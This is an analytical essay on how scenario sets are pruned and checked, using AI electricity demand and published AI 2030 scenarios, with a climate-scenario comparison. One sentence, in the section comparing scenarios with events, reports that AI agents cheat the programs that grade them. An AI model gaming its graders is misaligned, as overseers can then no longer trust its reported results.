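The simplest way to limit a scenario set is to use very few parameters. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, gives the example of the economist Anton Korinek, who varied only the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). His three scenarios were business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Anthropic likewise distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how difficult it is to make AI safe. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios.

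Scenario workshops often use a two-by-two grid. Participants choose the two drivers they consider most uncertain, take two extremes of each and develop the four combinations into stories. The grid leaves out intermediate values and treats every other driver as fixed or as a detail of the story. If AI's electricity use depends on model size, hardware, training runs and inference, a grid of any two won't show the effects of the other two.

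Even a set of four possible scenarios may be cut down. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) works through a simplified version of a 1972 exercise by the oil company Shell, using invented events. The two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East stays at peace. The paper develops one scenario in which war breaks out and a united cartel imposes an embargo, and another in which the region stays at peace and the cartel splits. It leaves out the other two combinations because an analyst would find them less insightful.

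One omitted outcome is a united cartel in a peaceful region, which Shell's own "surprise-free" scenario projected at the time. Scenario planners commonly want each story to challenge what their organisation expects. This is sensible for a workshop, but it makes them less likely to include the future in which present trends continue. A plausibility test has the opposite bias, since it mostly removes futures that look strange.

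According to Convergence Analysis, scenario grids become impractical with more than about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied how well EU competition law would work under different paths of AI development. Their parameters had 486 possible combinations, so they mostly assessed each parameter separately.

An analyst who assesses parameters separately can miss how they interact. For example, whether a later date for AGI is better depends on how difficult safety is. A later date leaves more time for safety research, but if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier date might be better because people would get the benefits sooner.

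### Rejecting contradictory pairs

Some studies begin with more combinations of parameter levels than anyone could read. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes the future of AI with 14 parameters, including the speed of progress, the leading developer and the strength of international governance. It reports 47 levels across these parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. However, its printed multiplication includes only 46 levels, and adding a 47th would raise the total to about 19 or 20 million.

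They reduced the set with morphological analysis. In this method, the analyst lists every parameter and its levels, judges whether each pair of levels could occur together, and deletes every combination that contains a rejected pair. Judging pairs is much less work than judging combinations because there are far fewer of them. The 46 levels form only 981 pairs.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) applies the method to human technology a thousand years from now, to help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for. It scores each pair from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent).

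| | Society | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 | 5 |
| Combinations | 16 | 360 |
| Pairs of levels | 20 | 113 |
| Lowest score accepted | 2 | 3 |
| Pairs rejected | 8 | 50 |
| Combinations left | 3 | 11 |

Rejecting 40% of the pairs in the society table removed 81% of the combinations. Pair checks cut this deeply because a combination survives only if all its pairs do. A combination of k parameters contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for the society table, 10 for the technology table and 91 for Kilian and colleagues' 14 parameters. If an analyst rejected just 5% of pairs and the rejections were scattered at random, the share of 14-parameter combinations left would be

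$$0.95^{91} \approx 0.9\%$$

In practice the rejections tend to cluster, so more combinations survive. Even so, one doubtful judgement about a pair of parameter values can remove every scenario that contains that pair.

A level can disappear this way without anyone deciding to exclude it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues used four levels for politics, but no surviving scenario includes "rule by none". The technology table had a level for technology whose smallest connected systems are larger than a micrometre, and no surviving scenario includes that either.

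The number of futures left also depended on how strict the test was. For technology, the researchers rejected pairs of moderate consistency that they would have accepted for society, after noting that a smaller set would be easier to analyze later. They also intended the check to remove unlikely qualities as well as impossible ones, so something missing from such a set isn't necessarily contradictory. They had excluded human extinction before any check.

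Haqq-Misra and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude to draft arguments for and against each pair. They found that this saved time but produced some wrong assessments, so they reviewed the results and made the final judgements themselves.

Checking parameters in pairs can miss contradictions among three. Any two of rapid growth in data centres, no growth in power supply and no fall in other electricity use can occur together, but all three cannot if there is no spare power. A pair can also look contradictory when a third parameter makes it possible. In the early 2010s, efficiency gains allowed computing to grow rapidly while electricity use stayed nearly flat.

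### Grouping similar futures

Removing contradictions usually leaves too many combinations for a report, so analysts also merge similar ones. Haqq-Misra and colleagues merged technology scenarios that differed in only a few details, then combined them with the society scenarios to get ten. For instance, they grouped machines that work under human direction with fully autonomous machines when the rest of the description was nearly the same. A study of AI risk would probably need to keep that distinction, though it may matter little to an astronomer.

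Kilian and colleagues asked specialists and other members of the AI safety community to rate each level separately, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. They gave each pair of levels the average of its two levels' ratings, then used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar ratings. The analyst chooses the number of groups. They settled on four scenarios, which they named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

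The average of two likelihood ratings does not measure how likely two things are to happen together. Respondents gave a fast takeoff an average rating of 45% and a timeline of more than 40 years a rating of 43%, so the pair averages 44%. But the two ratings were strongly negatively correlated across respondents. Even when two independent events each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%, while the average is 50%.

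The algorithm also grouped pairs by their ratings, so it could put two pairs that described different worlds together because people rated them equally likely and equally harmful. Rare pairs can be absorbed into a larger group whose average looks ordinary. Convergence Analysis adds that the four scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts' forecasts do. In the comments on *AI Alternative Futures*, the project's request for participants, the organiser conceded that the survey was "rather ambiguous".

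### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance asks whether each part of a future promotes or inhibits the others. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, used it to model the world in 2040. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, describe 11 factors, such as the economy, conflict, energy and information technology. Five factors have five possible states, two have four and four have three, which makes 45 states and

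$$5^5 \times 4^2 \times 3^4 = 4{,}050{,}000$$

combinations. Someone who spent one minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 34 years to read them all.

The research team made more than 1,800 judgements about how each state would affect the states of the other factors, scoring each from −3 to +3. A score is positive if one state promotes the other and negative if it inhibits it. The further the score is from zero, the more confident the team was. For example, a score of +3 shows high confidence that widespread state collapse would promote the fragmentation of the world order. The scores for one state's effects on all the states of another factor must add up to zero, so any positive scores must be balanced by negative ones.

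To test a combination, a program adds up the scores for the effects on each possible state:

$$\theta_{jk} = \sum_{i \ne j} c(i, z_i \to j, k)$$

where z_i is the state of factor i in the combination and c is the score for that state's effect on state k of factor j. The combination is consistent if, for every factor, the state it contains has the highest total θ.

Only 11 of the 4.05 million combinations passed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine similar ones as "Illiberal Decline", with weak growth, inequality and violence. Some of these differ only in how much the climate warms. The tenth is a global collapse called "Mad Max", and the last is a much better future called "Hope".

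Cross-impact balance favours futures whose conditions reinforce one another. As an invented example, suppose AI demand is either high or low and power supply is either ample or tight. High demand makes power tight, and low demand makes it ample. Ample power raises demand, and tight power lowers it. Each of the four combinations therefore leads to another, so the method rejects all of them as inconsistent, even though the market would cycle through them indefinitely.

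The same problem arises if the world is still changing in the target year. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the consistent combinations the world's most probable futures because they are stable. But if the world takes more than 15 years to reach a stable state, that state could be a poor description of 2040 even if it describes well where the world is heading.

A second calculation estimates how strongly each consistent future attracts the other combinations, by changing each inconsistent one step by step until it becomes consistent. More than three million combinations end in Illiberal Decline, about half a million in Mad Max and about ten thousand in Hope. These counts are not probabilities, because the real world starts from only one combination and the calculation weights all of them equally, including millions that look nothing like the present.

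Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values and perceptions influence their judgements, but expect unbiased errors to cancel out. This may be too optimistic for a method with a strict cut-off, because changing one score can decide whether a combination passes. They plan to publish the full matrix of judgements, which would let others test this by entering their own scores.

### Checking the path

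Both morphological analysis and cross-impact balance produce an end state but not the events that lead to it. Abdelwahed and colleagues instead used a program to search for sequences of events. Their study of international conflict covers six countries, which form 15 pairs. If each pair can be at war or not, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing at most five events, the program found 8 of these outcomes.

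Following the path can reveal contradictions that checking each step separately would miss. In the Shell example, only a united cartel can impose an embargo, and a united cartel can later split. Each event is possible when it happens, but together they leave a divided cartel still enforcing its embargo. The authors therefore added a rule that the cartel must stay united for as long as an embargo lasts.

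The program doesn't rank futures by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar ones. But it removes every future that takes more than five events to reach, however likely each event is, and it can't find a future that depends on a kind of event nobody entered.

### Trimming every parameter

Analysts often exclude extreme values before combining anything. Suppose an invented model has five independent parameters, and the analyst trims each to its central 80% by removing the lowest and highest tenth. The chance that all five parameters fall inside their trimmed ranges is

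$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

so two-thirds of the joint outcomes are gone. Most of them were not especially strange. The chance that exactly one parameter falls outside its range is

$$5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

A future with one unusual parameter is therefore more likely than a future with none, and the trimmed set contains only the second kind.

Fewer joint outcomes are lost when the parameters are correlated. If they always rise and fall together, they all leave their trimmed ranges at the same time, so 80% of joint outcomes remain. The next table assumes that the parameters are normally distributed with equal spreads and that the outcome depends on their sum. The same arithmetic applies to growth factors that are multiplied together, if their logarithms are normally distributed. The "all-high" scenario sets every parameter to the top of its trimmed range.

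| Correlation between each pair | Joint outcomes left | Chance of exceeding the all-high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% |

When parameters are independent, trimming removes most joint outcomes but still leaves a top scenario that is far too extreme. An author may call it a 90th-percentile case because every input is at its 90th percentile, but the true chance of exceeding it is 1 in 500. The bottom scenario is too extreme for the same reason.

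How much the trimming matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The range between the all-low and all-high scenarios is wide enough for someone who needs only total electricity use. But a company that depends on one supplier of memory chips needs to see what happens when that supply alone is unusually low, and the analyst has removed those cases.

### Dropping or merging unlikely outcomes

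A plausibility threshold removes scenarios whose probability is below a chosen level. Suppose that data centres in some region will use one of four amounts of electricity in 2035.

| Electricity use (TWh) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.35 |
| 600 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 0.20 |
| 1,800 | 0.10 |

The mean is 710 TWh. If the analyst drops everything with a probability below 15%, the 1,800 TWh case disappears. Rescaling the other three probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives a mean of

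$$\frac{0.35 \times 400 + 0.35 \times 600 + 0.2 \times 900}{0.9} \approx 589 \text{ TWh}$$

The threshold lowered expected demand by 17% and left no scenario above 900 TWh. An analyst who kept only a central case would probably choose the median, 600 TWh, which would have much the same effect.

Which cases a threshold removes also depends on how finely the analyst divides the future. If the analyst split the 900 TWh case into 850 and 950 TWh, with a probability of 10% each, both would fall below the 15% threshold and be dropped. If the analyst instead merged 900 and 1,800 TWh into one "high" case, it would have a probability of 30% and be kept. In a model with 4.05 million combinations, almost every combination is very improbable, so a threshold makes sense only for groups of combinations.

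Using a probability threshold to cut scenarios is no more reliable than the probability estimates themselves. For example, a scenario set based on the 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark would have left out the score that a model reached within a year.

Formal scenario reduction reassigns the probability of the scenarios it discards. Soroudi and Amraee describe a version called forward selection, which picks scenarios one at a time. It measures the distance between every pair of scenarios and first keeps the one closest on average to all the others, weighted by their probabilities. It then keeps adding whichever scenario most reduces the remaining distance, until the set is large enough. Finally, it adds each discarded scenario's probability to that of the nearest scenario it kept.

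With distance measured in TWh, the first step for the invented example gives the following average distances.

| Scenario kept | Average distance from the outcomes (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 400 | 310 |
| 600 | 250 |
| 900 | 370 |
| 1,800 | 1,090 |

The method keeps the 600 TWh case. Adding the 400 TWh case would reduce the average distance to 180 TWh, adding 900 would reduce it to 160, and adding 1,800 would reduce it to 130, so the method adds 1,800. It then adds the probabilities of the 400 and 900 TWh cases to that of the 600 TWh case. The reduced set gives 600 TWh a weight of 0.9 and 1,800 TWh a weight of 0.1, for a mean of 720 TWh.

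This set has one scenario fewer than the set the threshold produces, but its mean is much closer to the original. It keeps the high case but loses the low case and the difference between 600 and 900 TWh, which could matter to someone deciding whether to build one more power plant.

The close match in the mean is partly luck, because two shifts nearly cancel. Moving the 400 TWh case up to 600 adds 70 TWh to the mean, and moving the 900 TWh case down to 600 subtracts 60. Forward selection minimises distance, which does not guarantee a more accurate mean. If the analyst allows a third scenario, the method adds the 400 TWh case and the average distance falls again, but the mean changes to 650 TWh, further from the full set's 710.

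Forward selection can also remove extremes if they are improbable enough. Suppose the probability of 1,800 TWh is 5% instead of 10%, and that of 400 TWh is 40%. The method then keeps 400 and 600, and the mean falls from 640 to 520 TWh. The method gives an error of 100 TWh the same weight at every level of energy use. A planner who fears shortages could instead measure the distance between scenarios by the cost of being unprepared, which would make the method more likely to keep the high case.

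### The case for pruning

Despite these losses, the set has to be cut down, because nobody can use four million scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that workshops usually produce three to five stories, partly because participants have limited time. A computer can handle more, but even a few hundred may take too long if each requires a detailed simulation of the power grid. Soroudi and Amraee describe reduction as a trade-off between lost information and computational burden.

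Readers also need to understand how a future might come about. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anticipating futures* that a narrative helps people place themselves in a possible future, and that planning achieves little if people don't engage with it. Good narratives are much easier to write for four scenarios than for four hundred.

If impossible combinations stay in the set, a government could, for example, prepare for every utility's high case at once and spend heavily on a future that chip supply rules out. Consistency checks are most useful in cases like this, because physical limits and accounting identities give clear reasons to reject a combination. Judgements about which political systems or levels of technology belong together are far less certain.

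An analyst can cut down the set and still keep unlikely futures. Townend and colleagues recommend a selection that covers the bounds of what is possible and includes the improbable. Analysts can also show what they removed. Haqq-Misra and colleagues print their score for every pair, so a reader who disagrees with a score can work out which scenarios would return if it changed. Readers can't do this when a report publishes only the final stories.

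### Keeping every run

In scenario discovery, the analyst runs the model before choosing scenarios. The analyst starts with a plan and defines what would count as failure, such as a power shortage. A computer tests the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of parameter values and marks those in which the plan fails. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the failures, usually ranges of two or three parameters, and that description is used as the scenario.

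A good description includes most of the failures and few of the successes. These aims conflict because a broader description includes more failures but usually more successes too.

Chen and colleagues' inputs are simple enough to illustrate this. Suppose a plan succeeds if AI uses no more than 300 TWh in 2030. If we combine the input levels in all 64 ways and leave the inference ratio and other multipliers unchanged, the plan fails in nine cases. Eight of them occur when model size doubles every year. The approximate totals for those cases, in TWh, are as follows.

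| Energy saved by better hardware per year | 20 training runs a year | 12 | 8 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,440 | 860 | 570 | 360 |
| 20% | 800 | 480 | 320 | 200 |
| 30% | 410 | 250 | 160 | 100 |
| 35% | 280 | 170 | 110 | 70 |

The plan usually fails if model size doubles every year and hardware saves 20% or less. It fails in seven of the eight combinations that meet both conditions, and the whole set has nine failures. Using only the first condition would capture eight of the nine failures, but it would also include eight successes.

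In the full set, rapid growth and slow hardware progress together are nearly always enough to make the plan fail, and the planner can track both before 2030. Among the four published scenarios, only Baseline exceeds 300 TWh, and it combines those two conditions with 20 training runs a year. A planner who saw just those four might conclude that the plan fails only when all three coincide.

Nine failures among 64 combinations do not mean a 14% chance of failure, because the combinations may not be equally likely. Scenario discovery can identify a weakness without probabilities, but deciding how much to spend on fixing it requires some idea of how likely the dangerous conditions are.

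Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, took a related approach to US demand up to 2050. They looked for the conditions under which growth in demand outweighs gains in efficiency, but did not search automatically for failures. Their model multiplies the amount of AI computation by the energy needed for each operation to get electricity use. They varied how fast efficiency improves and how strongly demand responds to prices and incomes.

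Varying the assumed response to prices changed electricity use by no more than 5% in either direction. The response to income mattered far more. The baseline assumes that a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computation by 2.5%, and raising that figure to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Growth in demand outweighed efficiency gains at moderate responses to income when those gains were slow, but only at very high responses when they were rapid.

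The rapid case projected electricity use so low that Kim and colleagues called it implausible. A plausibility threshold would have removed the case, but they kept it as a stress test because it helped them find the point at which efficiency stops holding demand down.

Scenario discovery can find failures only within the parameters and ranges that a model's builders chose. Berkeley Lab's 2016 scenarios for US data centres had no parameter for the rise of AI, so running every combination of their inputs would not have revealed it.

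## Published scenario sets compared with what happened

Berkeley Lab's omission became obvious once the years it forecast had passed. Most AI scenario sets run to 2030, so they can only be partly checked now. But the events of 2025 and 2026 already show which futures the sets include.

A set passes a range test if every observed feature lies between the lowest and highest values in its scenarios. It passes a combination test if one scenario has all the observed features together. It passes a weight test if the authors gave that scenario a fair chance of happening. If y_i is the observed value of feature i, and x_ij is its value in scenario j, the range test requires

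$$\min_j x_{ij} \le y_i \le \max_j x_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i$$

and the combination test requires a single scenario j for which

$$|x_{ij} - y_i| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where ε is the error that the grader is willing to accept.

The range test is much easier to pass. Suppose a set describes the future using five yes-or-no questions and has two scenarios, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no". The set includes both answers to every question, so it passes the range test whatever happens. But it contains only 2 of the 32 possible combinations, and a future with three "yes" answers matches neither scenario.

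### Three sets for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on five uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Use | Access | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
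| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Across the scenarios, capability and safety cover the whole scale, but access is always at one end or the other. Of the two scenarios with the most capable AI, one has wide access but low use, and the other has heavy use but narrow access. No scenario combines very capable AI, wide access and heavy use.

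How GO-Science chose its scenarios helps explain such gaps. For its updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), it combined the extremes of the five uncertainties in 32 ways, cut these to 13 through consistency checks, and had experts vote for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Global cooperation scores no higher than 3 in any scenario, and GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers problems to solve.

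The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, stopped updating its five scenarios in April 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual, and by whether one actor or several control advanced AI. The scenarios, each with two endings, come from nine yes-or-no parameters, which have 512 possible combinations. CFG dropped some combinations as inconsistent. It also dropped a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because CFG considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small.

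*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, these scenarios informed the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They cover almost every possible pace of progress, so it would be hard for the actual pace to fall outside their range.

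### How the sets compare with 2025 and 2026

The verdicts in the next table are an independent reading of the scenarios, not the institutions' own. The OECD paper came out in February 2026, so only later events can test its scenarios.

| What happened | GO-Science, 2023 | CFG, 2025 | OECD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rose quickly | Inside the range | Inside the range | Inside the range |
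| The largest known training runs barely grew | Not one of the five uncertainties | The reverse in "Plateau" | Doesn't separate the scenarios |
| Leading companies were nearly level, with open models close behind | Wide access never comes with both high capability and heavy use | Possible under the parameters | Doesn't separate the scenarios |
| Revenue far exceeded forecasts | No score for revenue | Funding dries up in "Plateau" | Doesn't separate the scenarios |
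| A developer paused training and withheld a model | Not one of the five uncertainties | A related parameter was dropped | Doesn't separate the scenarios |

The clearest failure is in how CFG's "Plateau" scenario combines training compute with capability. In that scenario, the largest public models use well over 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, but capability levels off because developers run out of good data. In reality, capability rose quickly even though, as far as outsiders could tell, no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's by the end of 2025. CFG's "Big AI" scenario is closer because its agents do complex work, but it assumes that capability depends mainly on access to compute. That assumption could still hold for a company's total compute, which kept growing fast.

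In "Plateau", investors also lose enthusiasm and one European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. Instead, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and GO-Science's 2026 account of the leading developers names only American and Chinese ones. But "Plateau" is right about several smaller things: coding agents in routine use by mid-2026, the fastest progress in fields where answers are easy to check, and agents that cheat the programs that grade them.

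GO-Science's 2023 stories include turning points in 2025, which makes them easier to check. In "Wild West", authoritarian states begin to sell capable, cheap AI services around the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost a fraction as much to train as its Western competitors' models, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight models. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems that need less compute. Data centres were delayed, but the leading companies kept building general-purpose systems.

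"Wild West" was therefore right about who would offer AI, but the level of capability it assumed has so far been too low. GO-Science reported in 2026 that the leading companies' systems are "closely tied" and that an equally capable open-weight model appears about three months later. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If these trends continue to 2030, AI will combine high capability, wide access and heavy use, a combination missing from the 2023 set. However, only about one in four UK firms uses AI, so a grader could reasonably score use as moderate instead.

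The median revenue forecast from the AI Digest's participants was about half the outcome. None of the three scenario sets allows a similar measurement of error, because a description such as "investors are disappointed" can be wrong about the direction of revenue but gives no figure to compare with the outcome.

The omission of pauses is a more serious gap. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CFG's first list of 25 parameters included a company crossing one of its own safety thresholds, which in theory should force it to pause. CFG cut this parameter because it was unclear whether the company would find a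 way to continue, and because the main effects would be on other parameters.

### Where it is too early to judge

All three sets describe 2030. AI progress could still stall by then, which would make "AI Disappoints" look prescient. It is also too early to tell whether CFG was wrong to exclude scenarios that combined powerful open-weight models with no large-scale misuse. It defined a powerful open-weight model as one trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and large-scale misuse as an event that kills more than a million people, causes over $100 billion of damage or shifts an election result by more than 3%. Less powerful open-weight models have spread without any known misuse on that scale, which suggests the exclusion was a mistake, but models above the threshold may be more dangerous.

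Some wording makes the sets hard to prove wrong, even in 2030. GO-Science tells readers that the real future will include elements of every scenario. That is sensible advice for a policy workshop, but a set whose elements can be mixed freely passes the combination test automatically. CFG, in a separate file of its scenarios, calls its two axes "not precisely defined", so a grader would struggle to show that an outcome lies outside them.

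GO-Science's 2026 update filled some gaps in its 2023 scenarios but no longer covers capable AI that spreads slowly. Two of the new scenarios have intermediate access, and one, "Augmented Growth", has close cooperation and a largely good outcome. All the new scenarios with at least middling capability also have rapid adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could slow the spread of highly capable AI. The 2023 set included a version of that future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", rated 5 for capability and 2 for use.

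The scales also changed. In the new set, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and progress in the two slowest scenarios slows only after 2028. If progress had stopped in mid-2026, the outcome would have fallen below the set's range.

### The panel's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The weight test requires probabilities. GO-Science excluded estimates of likelihood from its 2026 report, and CFG presents its scenarios as plausible, not as predictions. FRI came closer to giving weights in 2025, when it described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 to its LEAP panel of experts and forecasters.

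In the slow scenario, AI can book a family holiday, write a decent short story and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. FRI asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, which is different from asking for the probability of each scenario. The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

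FRI first reported these shares as probabilities. A critic objected that a predicted vote share is a different quantity, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert gives probability p to a world that fits the rapid scenario. A share a of the panel would choose "rapid" in that world, and a share b would choose it in any other. The expected share s is

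$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

An answer of 23% could therefore come from very different beliefs.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it fits | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The answer also depends on whether the expert reports the average share or the most likely one. An expert who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI and a 49% chance of almost no progress might report the average share, 51%, or the most likely share, 100%.

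The critic also objected to the forced choice. An expert who expected AI to stall had to favour "slow", although that scenario includes large advances. It describes household robots, for example, of a kind that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect until 2032. A reader who takes the 28% as the chance of the slow scenario as written would therefore overestimate the chance of such robots and ignore the chance of a stall.

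One of the survey's authors, not speaking officially for FRI, replied that "best match" covers futures outside the range of the scenarios. They added that the question was not meant to study extremes, that other questions in the survey covered a wider range, and that more scenarios would tire respondents and make their answers worse. Asking about the panel's eventual vote also let FRI reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, so the panel disagreed about the present as well as the future.

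FRI accepted the objection about reporting and by December 2025 had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The forced choice is easier to defend as a way to compare people's views than as a source of weights, because nobody can tell how much of the 28% represents a stall.

### The longer record of climate scenarios

Climate scientists have compared scenarios with events for much longer. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without assigning them probabilities. *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO₂ emissions* (Raupach and colleagues, 2007) found that emissions growth had risen from 1.1% a year in the 1990s to more than 3% a year in 2000–2004, faster than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive group of scenarios.

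Manning and colleagues (2010) disagreed in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO₂ emission scenarios*. The earlier comparison used averages across groups of scenarios, which hid some of the spread. Recent emissions were within the range of the individual scenarios that climate modellers mostly used. The result of a range test can therefore depend on whether the data are compared with individual scenarios or group averages.

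Growth then slowed to roughly 1% a year in the 2010s, and the error reversed. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO₂ emissions and economic growth* (Burgess et al., 2021) compared later baselines, which assume no new climate policy, with data from 2005 to 2017. Emissions grew more slowly than projected, mostly because income per person did too.

The longest dispute is about RCP8.5, the highest of the standard pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that researchers often presented it as the likely result of inaction, although it required coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100. Schwalm and colleagues (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions* that the pathway's total CO₂ emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the actual total.

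Both claims can be true because pathways that start from the same point stay close together for years, so a good match over 15 years is weak evidence about the following 80. Total emissions can also match when errors in fossil fuels and land use offset each other. By 2025, van Vuuren and colleagues, who were designing the next generation of scenarios, considered it implausible that emissions would be as high as in the old top pathway, given cheap renewables, climate policies and recent trends.

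In *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C of warming by 2100*, Pielke and colleagues (2022) kept only scenarios whose growth in fossil emissions was close to observations from 2005 to 2020 and to IEA projections up to 2050. The remaining scenarios had median warming of 2.2 °C. Pielke and colleagues cautioned that this subset does not represent every possible path.

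The earlier record supports the objection that such filters remove surprises. An analyst who in 2000 kept only scenarios with growth near 1.1% a year would have expected emissions to rise 12% in a decade, whereas growth of 3% a year raises them 34%. An analyst who filtered by the growth of 2000–2004 would have kept the highest scenarios just before growth slowed. Filtering is safer when something physical, such as power plants that last for decades, keeps the trend from changing quickly.

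AI has less of that inertia. CFG cited METR's seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. Keeping only scenarios near that rate would have excluded scenarios with the faster growth that occurred the following year.

### Scenarios with and without probabilities

In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence as "scenario-structuring tools" instead of optimising around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want AI planners to do the same, choosing plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is inadequate. They rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals, but specific dates as weak ones.

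The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that the 2000 emissions scenarios should have explicit probabilities. Without them, he warned, users would choose whichever scenarios they liked or treat them all as equally likely. Two of the scenarios' developers, Grübler and Nakićenović, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, which are not available for societies' future choices.

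Much of the disagreement depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L in a scenario with probability p. The precaution is worth buying if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 1%. A government that is sure the probability is between 5% and 40% can decide without narrowing the range. If the measure costs $20 billion, the threshold is 20%, and the same government needs a better estimate before it can decide.

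Sarma and colleagues recognise the danger of relying on severity alone. With a large enough L, even a tiny probability justifies almost any spending, and money spent preparing for one unlikely disaster can't be spent preparing for another. They recommend investments that are useful in most scenarios, such as government staff who can test AI systems. For security measures, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. Following that advice still requires judging which timelines are plausible, which means roughly estimating their probability.

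They also complain that a bare forecast doesn't tell officials how their own actions would change the odds, and propose conditional questions instead. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), comes close to this. Its experts forecast that US economic growth would rise to about 4% a year if AI progress were rapid, compared with a median forecast of 2.5% without that condition. In the rapid case, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

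A conditional forecast doesn't depend on how likely its scenario is, so two readers can use the same 4% even if they disagree about the odds of rapid progress. The paper also found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how fast AI would progress. A scenario set that varies the pace of progress, such as the OECD's, therefore can't represent the main disagreement about the economy unless it also varies the economic effects within each scenario.

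### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make governments complacent. A forecast of danger can lead people to prevent it.

Suppose that the risk of a serious accident is 40% if nobody warns of it, and that each percentage point of published risk leads to precautions that lower the true risk by half a point. If p is the published risk, the true risk is

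$$r = 0.40 - 0.5\,p$$

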